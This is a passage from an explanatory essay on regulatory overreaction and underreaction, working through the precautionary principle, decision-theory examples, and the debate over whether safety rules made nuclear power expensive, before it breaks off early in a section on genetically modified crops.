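# Overreaction and underreaction in technology regulation: what the historical cases show

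## The two errors a regulator can make

Regulators usually have to decide how to handle a new technology or suspected hazard before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and they can err in two ways. Overreaction means restricting a technology or acting against a hazard more than the actual danger justifies. Underreaction means doing too little, or acting too late, about a real danger. Lawyers, economists and environmental scientists have long argued over which error does more damage, and people who disagree about how to govern AI now argue over the same question.

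Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in regulating AI. AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Without settled evidence, people turn to precedents. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites nuclear power as a technology that regulation stopped while the rest of society moved on. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* cites Thomas Midgley's inventions, the lead additive for petrol and the refrigerant Freon, which poisoned people and damaged the ozone layer. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagree about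 whether such precedents apply to AI at all.

Five cases come up again and again:

| Case | The charge, as advocates put it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Excessive safety rules held back a clean source of electricity | Overreaction |
| Genetically modified crops | Governments, above all in Europe, blocked useful crops without evidence of harm | Overreaction |
| Leaded petrol | Officials allowed its sale for decades after health scientists raised the alarm in 1925 | Underreaction |
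| Ozone depletion | Governments were slow to act on a 1974 warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators | Underreaction |
| Pandemic preparedness | Governments spent too little on a danger that experts had told them to expect | Underreaction |

The right-hand column is disputed. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a large collection of case histories, lists Europe's rules on genetically modified organisms, which critics consider a mistake, among five examples that illustrate the value of precaution.

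### Danger and action

In a hypothetical case, a new food preservative prevents two deaths a year from food poisoning, or 40 over twenty years. Some laboratory evidence suggests that it causes cancer. If it does, unrestricted sale will kill 1,000 people over the same twenty years; otherwise it will kill nobody. The regulator can ban the preservative or allow it.

| | Regulator bans it | Regulator allows it |
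|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | Justified action: 40 die of food poisoning | False negative: 1,000 die of cancer |
| Danger is not real | False positive: 40 die of food poisoning | Justified inaction: nobody dies |

The researchers Hansen and Tickner define a regulatory false positive roughly as a measure taken against a suspected risk that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist. A regulatory false negative is a real risk that regulators left alone despite early warnings. An early warning is the first credible scientific evidence that a product or situation may cause serious harm. If no scientist had suspected the preservative, it would be odd to call the 1,000 deaths a regulator's mistake.

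Statisticians call these errors type I and type II, but the labels are used inconsistently in writing on regulation, where a type I error can mean too much caution or too little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines a type I error as asserting a link that does not exist, and a type II error as failing to detect one that does. Scientists guard mainly against type I errors, because a false claim misleads everyone who builds on it. Several philosophers think that regulators should guard more against type II errors, since a false belief that a substance is safe can kill people. Writers on medicines, however, often start from the assumption that a drug is no good until someone shows otherwise. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore defines the type 1 error as allowing a harmful drug.

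The table also leaves out some of a real regulator's options. Suppose the preservative does cause cancer, but only at high doses, and a limit on the dose would cut cancer deaths from 1,000 to 10 while keeping all the protection against food poisoning. Then 40 people die under a ban and 10 under the limit. The ban is not a false positive, because the danger was real, but it is still an overreaction, because 30 more people die than under the milder rule. Nobody disputes that a nuclear reactor can release radiation, but critics of nuclear power rules say the rules went much further than the risk warranted. Anyone who looks only for imaginary dangers will miss this kind of overreaction. Underreaction is also broader than the false negative, since a regulator can act against a real danger and still set the limit far too high.

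A measure can also create a new danger, which risk analysts call a countervailing risk. Some refiners, for example, replaced the lead in petrol with another additive, MTBE. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards and the responses to them, includes a chapter on MTBE.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known advice to regulators in this position is the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of it and finds them incompatible with one another. Under the weak forms, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify inaction. Under the strong forms, whoever wants to carry on an activity must first show that it is safe.

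The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when "serious or irreversible damage" is threatened, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". For the preservative, this means the regulator may not dismiss a ban merely because the cancer evidence is incomplete, but must still ask whether a ban is worth 40 deaths from food poisoning.

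In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version of the principle a truism, but a useful one because not everyone accepts it. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

The standard strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Unlike the Rio text, it calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the damage would be serious or irreversible. It also omits the term "cost-effective" and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity,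 rather than the public." Under this rule, the preservative stays banned until its maker shows that it is safe. The participants also wanted regulators to examine alternatives, including no action, so the text is less one-sided than its critics tend to suggest.

The effect of shifting the burden of proof to the maker depends on what the maker has to prove. A rule that required proof of absolute safety would stop everything, because such proof is impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a common misconception that shifting the burden requires this. On its account, proponents must show safety to a set threshold, where previously opponents had to show harm to one. Shifting the burden also changes who has a motive to study the risks. A company that can sell until someone proves harm benefits from leaving the question unstudied. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong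 Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form partly on this ground, arguing that it gives firms a clear message to research the risks of their products.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart has sorted the versions between these poles into a sequence, which Sunstein reproduces. In the mildest, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. In the second, regulators add a margin of safety, for instance by setting the permitted dose of the preservative well below the lowest dose that harmed animals. In the third, they require the best available technology from any activity that might do substantial harm. In the strongest, they prohibit the activity unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. Sunstein objects that the strong versions forbid every course of action, since a ban carries risks too. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports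 a common form of the complaint, that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on the version. The European Environment Agency tries to avoid both problems with a working definition that requires officials to weigh the pros and cons of action and of inaction, and to consider who bears them.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

The regulator in the example does not know which row of the table applies. Suppose it also does not yet know that dose matters, so it can only choose between a ban and free sale. If its scientists put the chance that the preservative causes cancer at 10%, free sale leads to 100 deaths on average (10% of 1,000) and a ban leads to 40. A regulator that wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore choose the ban. There is a 90% chance, though, that the preservative is harmless, in which case the ban will cause 40 deaths and prevent none, even though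 it was a reasonable decision.

A good decision to allow sale can also turn out badly. If the scientists put the chance of harm at 1%, free sale leads to 10 deaths on average and is the better choice. But one time in a hundred it will kill 1,000 people, and a later inquiry will find that somebody had warned of this. The two choices are equal at 4%, because 4% of 1,000 is 40, the number of deaths from a ban. This is the break-even probability, the chance of harm above which a precaution prevents more harm than it causes.

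People accept this logic at home. They buy smoke alarms and insurance, as Sunstein notes, and few regret the expense when the house does not burn down. The outcome of a regulatory decision likewise cannot show by itself that officials judged badly. That also depends on what they knew or could have found out, and on how probable the harm looked to a competent person at the time. Writers on regulation tend to forget this when they cite heavy restriction of a technology that turned out to be harmless, or light restriction of a harmful one, as proof of bad judgement.

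Often nobody could have estimated the probability of harm. Some philosophers then recommend the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. For the preservative, the rule always picks the ban, even if the chance of cancer is one in a million, because the worst case is 40 deaths under a ban and 1,000 without one. This is plainly excessive as a general policy, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the rule to cases where nobody can estimate the odds reliably, there is little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Much of the dispute over precaution is about whether a given technology meets those conditions.

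For *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked contributors to date the first warning about each hazard: 1896 for injuries from radiation, 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. These dates help show what officials could have known, but not how strong each warning looked at the time among all the others, including those that proved wrong. The value of a measure also changes with time. According to *More or less precaution?*, acting against smoking in the 1950s and 1960s would have been precaution against a likely hazard, but by the 1990s governments could only prevent a widely known harm.

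### Losses compared with what?

Anyone who says that a policy caused 40 deaths is comparing what happened with an unobserved counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different policy. The estimate of 40 deaths from the ban depends on the assumption that, without it, people would have eaten the preservative for all twenty years. If a rival firm would have introduced an equally good and undoubtedly safe product after five years, the ban caused 10 deaths.

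Decision theorists make the comparison using regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the preservative is harmless, the regret of banning it is 40 deaths. If it causes cancer, allowing it leads to 1,000 deaths, but the regret is 960 because 40 people would have died even under a ban.

Real estimates depend just as heavily on such assumptions. Pandolfi writes in *The Invisible Graveyard* that about 30,000 Americans may have died because the United States approved beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, three years after Britain. That figure rests on assumptions about how many Americans would have taken the drugs in those years and how many of them the drugs would have saved, since nobody observed either number. A claim that earlier action on a pollutant would have saved a given number of lives needs similar assumptions,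 including one about what industry would have used instead.

People harmed by delayed approval are also hard to identify. A patient injured by a bad drug has a name, a medical file and perhaps a lawyer, but one who died because a good drug was still awaiting approval looks like any other patient who died of the disease, and the family has no reason to blame an agency. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the American free-market foundation FEE, calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard". Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) argues that the FDA gives too much weight to harms it causes by approving a drug and too little to harms it causes by withholding one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve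 a new drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. Mistaken approvals are also easier to detect, because a drug's harms can be observed once patients take it, while the benefits of a withheld drug cannot.

Medicines are a special case, however, because a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so officials block it by doing nothing. Leaded petrol and CFCs were already on sale, so officials allowed them by doing nothing, and the visible cost was that of restricting them. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later. A manufacturer knows at once what a ban will cost it, but a worker who breathes in asbestos may not fall ill for decades. The victims of late action are easier to identify than people who missed a benefit,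 but often only once it is too late to help them. Until then, the pressure on a regulator may favour delay.

There are three competing views of what the five cases show. The first is that caution does more harm than delay, because the lost benefits of restricted technologies exceed the harm that regulators prevented. The second is that delay does more harm. The head of the European Environment Agency took something close to this position in 2001, writing that "we have all acted too late in many areas". Either error could be worse because it happens more often or because it does more damage each time. The third view is that neither error is worse in general, and that the balance depends on how likely and how reversible the harm is, and on what people would use instead of the technology.

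## The case that caution costs more: nuclear power

Nuclear reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, far less than their builders once expected. Project Independence, the Nixon administration's answer to the oil crisis of 1973, called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000. The country has fewer than 100 reactors today. People who blame excessive caution for the shortfall argue roughly as follows:

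1. Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) frightened the public more than the radiation warranted.
2. Governments responded with stricter rules, longer reviews and, in some countries, orders to close reactors.
3. The rules and delays made new reactors so expensive that utilities stopped building them.
4. Utilities burned coal and gas instead.
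5. Pollution from the coal and gas killed many more people than reactors ever have.

Nearly all specialists accept that coal smoke is deadlier than nuclear power. They disagree mainly about whether safety rules caused the rise in costs, and whether utilities would have kept ordering reactors if the rules had been milder.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

The website Our World in Data has compiled figures on deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

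| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

On these figures, coal is about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl, and some scientists have predicted far more. In a 2006 report for the Greens in the European Parliament, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner predicted 30,000 to 60,000 eventual cancer deaths, which is among the highest scientific estimates. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 60,000 deaths would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour to the nuclear figure. That would make nuclear power much deadlier than wind or solar, but coal would still be about 40 times as deadly as nuclear.

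The coal and gas figures come from a 2007 study of European power stations. They would be lower for a station with modern filters and higher for one upwind of a crowded Indian city. A 2010 National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, also found coal deadlier than nuclear power, estimating that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year.

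When a utility gives up on a reactor, the number of deaths that result depends on what replaces it. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At the rates in the table, generating that much electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, gas would kill 22, and wind would kill almost nobody. American utilities that gave up on reactors around 1980 relied heavily on coal. A utility that gives up on one now has cleaner options, so the same decision leads to fewer deaths.

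### Reactors that nobody built

The largest estimate of the loss comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They calculate that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl took away 318 million years of human life, almost all of them in democracies, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the finding and added the claim that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States.

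To get the number, the economists first compared the growth in operating reactors before and after the 1986 accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a reactor. Afterward, the average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year, which comes to 389 fewer reactors across all 34 countries over 38 years. Next they used satellite measurements of haze over the city nearest each nuclear plant from 2001 to 2020. Excluding China, haze fell by about a fifth once a plant opened, and it had not been falling beforehand. Finally they converted haze into fine particles, and particles into life expectancy, using an index from the University of Chicago. They estimated that each additional plant saves 816,058 life-years, and multiplied that by 389 to get the total.

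The 0.3 is the lowest of three estimates, and the other two, 0.6 and 0.7, would roughly double the loss. Other choices raise the total, however. The 389 counts reactors, while the 816,058 applies to a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors, so multiplying the two figures probably overstates the loss. The calculation also assigns the same loss to a plant that would have opened in 2020 as to one that would have opened in 1987.

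The counterfactual is even more doubtful. It assumes that without Chernobyl, reactor fleets would have kept growing at their earlier pace for 38 years. The United States, which had 90 reactors in 1985, would have 173 more than it does now, and Britain, which had 38, would have 40 more. But reactors take many years to build, so the number that opened in the late 1980s depended on orders from the early 1970s. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered none between 1978 and the Chernobyl accident, so there was hardly anything left for the accident to stop. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could explain why half-built plants opened late, but not why utilities ordered no reactors in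 the eight years before the accident.

Makarin and colleagues label the paper preliminary and warn readers not to take the estimate literally. They also leave out accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had, because meltdowns are too rare for them to estimate the harm. Even so, if caution was really the cause, the loss could be far larger than the harm from Chernobyl itself. A tenth of their total is 32 million life-years. If 60,000 people die of cancer because of Chernobyl and each loses 15 years, the accident's toll is 0.9 million life-years.

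Their paper also suggests that fear was not solely to blame. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who took more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give more anti-nuclear speeches but showed no new interest in other health or clean-air issues. Some of the apparent precaution may have been an effort by the fossil fuel industry to fight a competitor.

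Restricting new reactors can also make nuclear power less safe. Democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running, and after Chernobyl the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. In engineers' models, the older designs have 1,000 core damage events per 100 million years of operation, compared with 3 to 60 for newer ones.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, date the damage from the Three Mile Island accident instead. They built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that represents the United States without the accident. By that comparison, the United States could have had 200 more reactors. Applying the same method to patents, they found a shortfall worth about $3 billion in the branch of nuclear physics that deals with getting energy from radioactive sources. Because patents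 and reactor size had grown together, they inferred that today's reactors would have been about three times as powerful. Nuclear power would then supply 94% of the present grid rather than 18%. Coal would have disappeared by 2002 and gas by 2010, and the country would have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Much of this depends on the threefold gain in power, which is hard to believe. Reactor designs had already reached nearly 1.5 gigawatts by the late 1970s. France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after 1979, yet the largest in the world still produce less than 1.8 gigawatts. American research might have raised output further, but there is no sign of this in the countries that kept building.

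### Reactors that governments closed

The cost of closing a working reactor is easier to estimate than the cost of not building one, because nobody has to guess whether a utility would have built it or at what price. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Germany cancelled planned extensions to its reactors' operating lives, and within about three months it had committed to closing them all by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to model which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that German coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. It also found that even high estimates of the benefits from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste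 fell far short of the costs. The later version that Makarin and colleagues cite puts the cost lower, at three to eight billion euros a year.

This is the best evidence that caution about nuclear power has killed people. But it concerns a phase-out required by law, and Germany could have kept its safety rules unchanged without closing any reactors. The yearly figure is also specific to one grid in the years after 2011, and it would shrink as wind and solar power replaced coal.

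After the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors. Utilities replaced them with imported fossil fuels, electricity prices rose, and households used less power, including for heating. More people then died in very cold weather. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 such deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. That exceeds the 1,232 deaths they cite from the evacuation around the plant, and the Japanese government has attributed only one death to the radiation itself. The estimate excludes any deaths from dirtier air. The government could have prevented some of the cold-weather deaths by subsidising winter heating, even with the reactors shut.

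Japan also had a reason to inspect its reactors. Tsunami waves of up to 14 metres hit the Fukushima plant, which had a 5.7-metre sea wall and kept its backup generators in the basement. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood higher behind a 14.7-metre wall, and it shut down safely. Poberejsky and Gex quote the head of the official inquiry, who called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen. The accident was therefore a case of underreaction, even if the response to it was an overreaction. Inspecting every plant for the same weakness was sensible, but keeping nearly all of them shut at once for years is much harder to defend.

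### Did safety rules make reactors expensive?

Cost is the usual explanation for why Western countries almost stopped building reactors. Closures do not explain it. Critics of regulation therefore have to show that the rules raised the cost.

Engineers generally expect a technology to get cheaper by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time the total amount built doubles. Forecasts for nuclear power have used rates of 1% to 10%. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found a rate of −115%, which means that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built in quantity, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

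They then broke down the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

Regulation could still have raised costs even though the reactor design hardly changed, because a rule can double the hours people spend checking and certifying a plant's pipes without changing the pipes themselves. The government cost database behind the figures lists several causes for the rise, beginning with the spread of safety rules and standards. Requirements changed during construction, so designers redrew plans and crews redid finished work. Managers became preoccupied with inspections, and morale fell.

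To separate safety from other causes of rising costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled in detail the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections that slowed the work on site, and roughly another 30% to research and redesign. They attribute most of the rest to work that got worse for other reasons, such as low morale and missing tools.

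The 30% figure for safety's share needs careful interpretation. The containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement about why work slowed. Safety's full share is probably higher, because part of the redesign was also for safety. The new containment let air cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help.

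Productivity data support both sides. The amount of steel and concrete that a nuclear worker installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in American construction generally, and it dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation was a cause. But researchers who interviewed the workers found that crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or different trades had clashing schedules. Competent management could have fixed much of that under any set of rules.

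Newer work tries to divide the blame among the parties to a project. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two cost models of American plants that opened in 1987. One represents the best-run projects and the other the typical project, which took 26 months longer and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They attribute the extra cost as follows:

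| Who caused the overrun | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. If the subcontractors are slightly less competent than assumed, for example, their share of the extra cost rises from 26% to 38%. More importantly, the best-run plants also had to follow the American rules of the 1980s. The comparison can therefore show how much the regulator contributed to the gap between a good project and a typical one, but not how much the rules added to the cost of both. This means the 22% figure is not regulation's share of the full price of a reactor.

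Forsyth and colleagues' study, which is mainly about contracts, helps explain why even a small regulatory delay can become expensive. The firm that causes an overrun is often not the firm that pays for it. In their model, construction subcontractors on a fixed-price contract lose $61 million because of other people's mistakes, and firms in that position tend to sue. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, late regulatory approvals led to an $800 million dispute between the owners and their contractors. Contracts that reimburse costs and add a profit avoid most such disputes but give nobody a reason to save money.

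Comparing countries offers another test, because they build reactors under different rules but the same physics. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They used the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. In the United States this cost roughly tripled among reactors started after 1967 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, then rose further for those still under construction when it happened. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell by half between 1971 and 2008. They concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive.

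Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison was misleading because overnight costs exclude the interest that builds up on a late project, and because the data included early demonstration reactors that distort the trend. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that hardly any independently verified cost data exist for South Korea, Japan or China. Even if the Korean numbers are right, they do not isolate the effect of regulation, because South Korea had one state-owned utility building similar reactors repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities each ordered their own variant.

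Local politics also seems to affect construction costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. This is only a correlation, but a general shortage of skilled builders in those states probably doesn't explain it, because that should have raised the cost of coal plants too.

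Regulation was very probably a large cause of the American cost rise, though nobody has measured how large. But an expensive rule is not necessarily an overreaction. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about ¥21.5 trillion, then over $180 billion. Rules that prevented one such accident in a fleet of 100 reactors would be worth almost $2 billion per reactor. The two new reactors at Vogtle had a budget of $14 billion and cost more than $30 billion, an overrun of more than $8 billion per reactor. If rules caused a fifth of that overrun, they may have been worth the money, but if they caused most of it, they cost more than preventing a Fukushima would justify.

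### The slump before Three Mile Island

Hansen and Tickner object that the order of events in the usual account is wrong. American utilities were already deferring reactors in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was weak.

Interest adds a lot to the cost of a reactor because a utility spends nearly all the money before it sells any electricity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over ten years. With interest at 4%, it owes about $1.22 billion when the reactor opens, and at 12% it owes about $1.86 billion. For a gas plant that takes two years to build, interest at 12% adds only about 12% to the cost. At the same time, demand fell short of what utilities had expected. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every decade, and utilities had ordered reactors assuming that this growth would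 continue.

About 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex accept this, and that demand was growing too slowly for all the planned reactors, but they argue that the accident made things much worse. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before 1979. Utilities lose far more by abandoning a half-built reactor than by cancelling a plan, so something must have changed. But American interest rates peaked in the early 1980s, during a recession that also cut demand, so the same cancellations also have a financial explanation.

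A better defense of the regulatory explanation is that rules were tightening long before 1979. The government's quality standards grew steadily more specific during the 1970s, down to how crews should place concrete and test steel bars. Lovering and her co-authors found steep cost rises in reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the accident caused nuclear power's decline in America, but it weakens the case against regulation less.

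Market competition has also closed working reactors. By 2020, four American plants had shut although they could have applied to run for longer, and cheap natural gas and falling prices for renewable power threatened others. Their owners were losing money, partly because coal and gas plants do not pay for the deaths their pollution causes. If each death is valued at $10 million, the coal figure in the earlier table comes to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than most American households pay for electricity. If governments had charged coal plants anything like that, many more reactors would have been worth building and keeping. Much of the loss that critics blame on too much caution about nuclear power could equally be blamed on too little caution about coal.

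### The dispute over small doses

Critics of nuclear regulation often trace its costs to one assumption about radiation. High doses clearly cause cancer. At low doses the effect, if there is one, is too small to find among all the cancers that people get anyway. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe:

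extra risk of fatal cancer ≈ 0.0005 × dose in rem

The rem is the American unit of radiation dose, and people receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. A nuclear worker who receives the legal maximum of 5 rem in a year takes on an extra risk of about 1 in 400. The average dose to people living near Three Mile Island was 0.0017 rem, which works out to an extra risk of less than 1 in a million.

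If a million people each receive 0.01 rem, the model predicts five deaths from cancer. About 200,000 of those people will die of cancer in any case, so no study could confirm or refute the prediction. Opponents of the model think that the body repairs such slight damage and that the true number is zero.

If every dose of radiation does some harm, it makes sense to keep reducing doses even below the legal limit, and American rules have required this for about 50 years. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that operators must keep reducing exposure until it is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The engineer Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that this rule makes cheap nuclear power impossible. When a reactor is cheaper than its competitors, the owner can afford more protection, so more protection counts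 as "reasonable" until the reactor is no longer cheaper.

President Trump took up the complaint in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, arguing that they lacked a sound scientific basis. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and some experimental ones, dropped ALARA in 2025 without consulting the public.

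The NRC only partly agreed with the president in the proposal it released on 1 July 2026. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the agency decided that the linear model is still the best basis for regulation because no alternative has enough scientific support. The proposal would keep the existing dose limits, with case-by-case exceptions, but replace ALARA with fixed steps: training for workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year, individual monitoring above 0.5 rem, and stricter measures near the limit of 5 rem. Operators could also refuse further protection because of its cost. The NRC suggests $5,200 per rem avoided for one person as an example of a reasonable ceiling. Under the linear model, that is about $10 million for each death prevented, which is close to what American agencies usually pay to save a life. Such a ceiling would answer Devanney's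 objection without abandoning the model.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, sees no technical reason for eliminating ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). The American Nuclear Society has complained that in practice ALARA often means the lowest possible dose, whatever the cost. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases from plants, and that existing operators could keep their current programmes. The rule was not yet final in late August, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it.

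The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the text of the proposal, estimates savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, has estimated that regulation costs the average nuclear plant around $60 million a year. If both figures are roughly right, ALARA accounts for well under 1% of what regulation costs existing plants, and it cannot be the main reason nuclear power is expensive to run.

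New reactors may benefit more, since the estimate leaves out effects the agency could not quantify. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that he expected little change at existing large plants but that clearer requirements could help companies design and build smaller ones faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

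Other parts of the overhaul bear more directly on construction costs. The NRC is working on more than 20 further rules in response to the order. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes one that would limit environmental reviews and another that would change how the agency licenses reactors, oversees their safety and approves sites. Some companies could also leave out the thick containment building if they showed on paper that their reactor was safe without it. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects in SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* that American regulators are now adopting many of the features they criticised in the Soviet system after Chernobyl. No utility has yet built a reactor under the new rules, so it will be years before anyone can tell how much the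 old rules added to the price.

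## The case that caution costs more: genetically modified crops

Both sides of the nuclear power debate agree that radiation can kill, but the two sides of the debate over genetically modified crops disagree even about whether there was ever a danger worth regulating. A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed directly, rather than by crossing parent plants and selecting among the offspring. Most of those on the market are transgenic, meaning they carry a gene from a species that could not have bred with the crop. Insect-resistant crops use a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to make a protein that kills certain caterpillars and beetles. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray the whole field.

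American farmers began planting both kinds on a large scale in 1996. By 2019 farmers worldwide were growing about 190 million hectares of modified crops, nearly all of it soy, maize, cotton and rapeseed. The area rose another 10% by 2024, across 32 countries, according to SEARCA's *Scientists, regulators, media push unified biotech policy*. Europe grows almost none, apart from one insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal. Critics say this caution cost European farmers money and, much worse, spread to poor countries that needed the crops more.

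### Two ways to approve a crop

In the European Union, a company needs authorisation for each modified crop before anyone may plant it or sell it as food. It submits data on the inserted DNA, the plant's nutrients, possible poisons and allergens, and effects on wildlife. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the data, the European Commission drafts a decision, and national governments vote on it. They hardly ever reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission usually has to decide alone. Since 2015, a government has also been able to ban cultivation of an approved crop on its territory without showing that the crop is dangerous, and 17 countries soon did so.

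The United States adopted a different principle in 1986, that regulators should look at the traits of the finished product rather than how it was made. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates the Bt protein as a pesticide, and the FDA advises companies on food safety. This consultation is voluntary, but in practice companies go through it.

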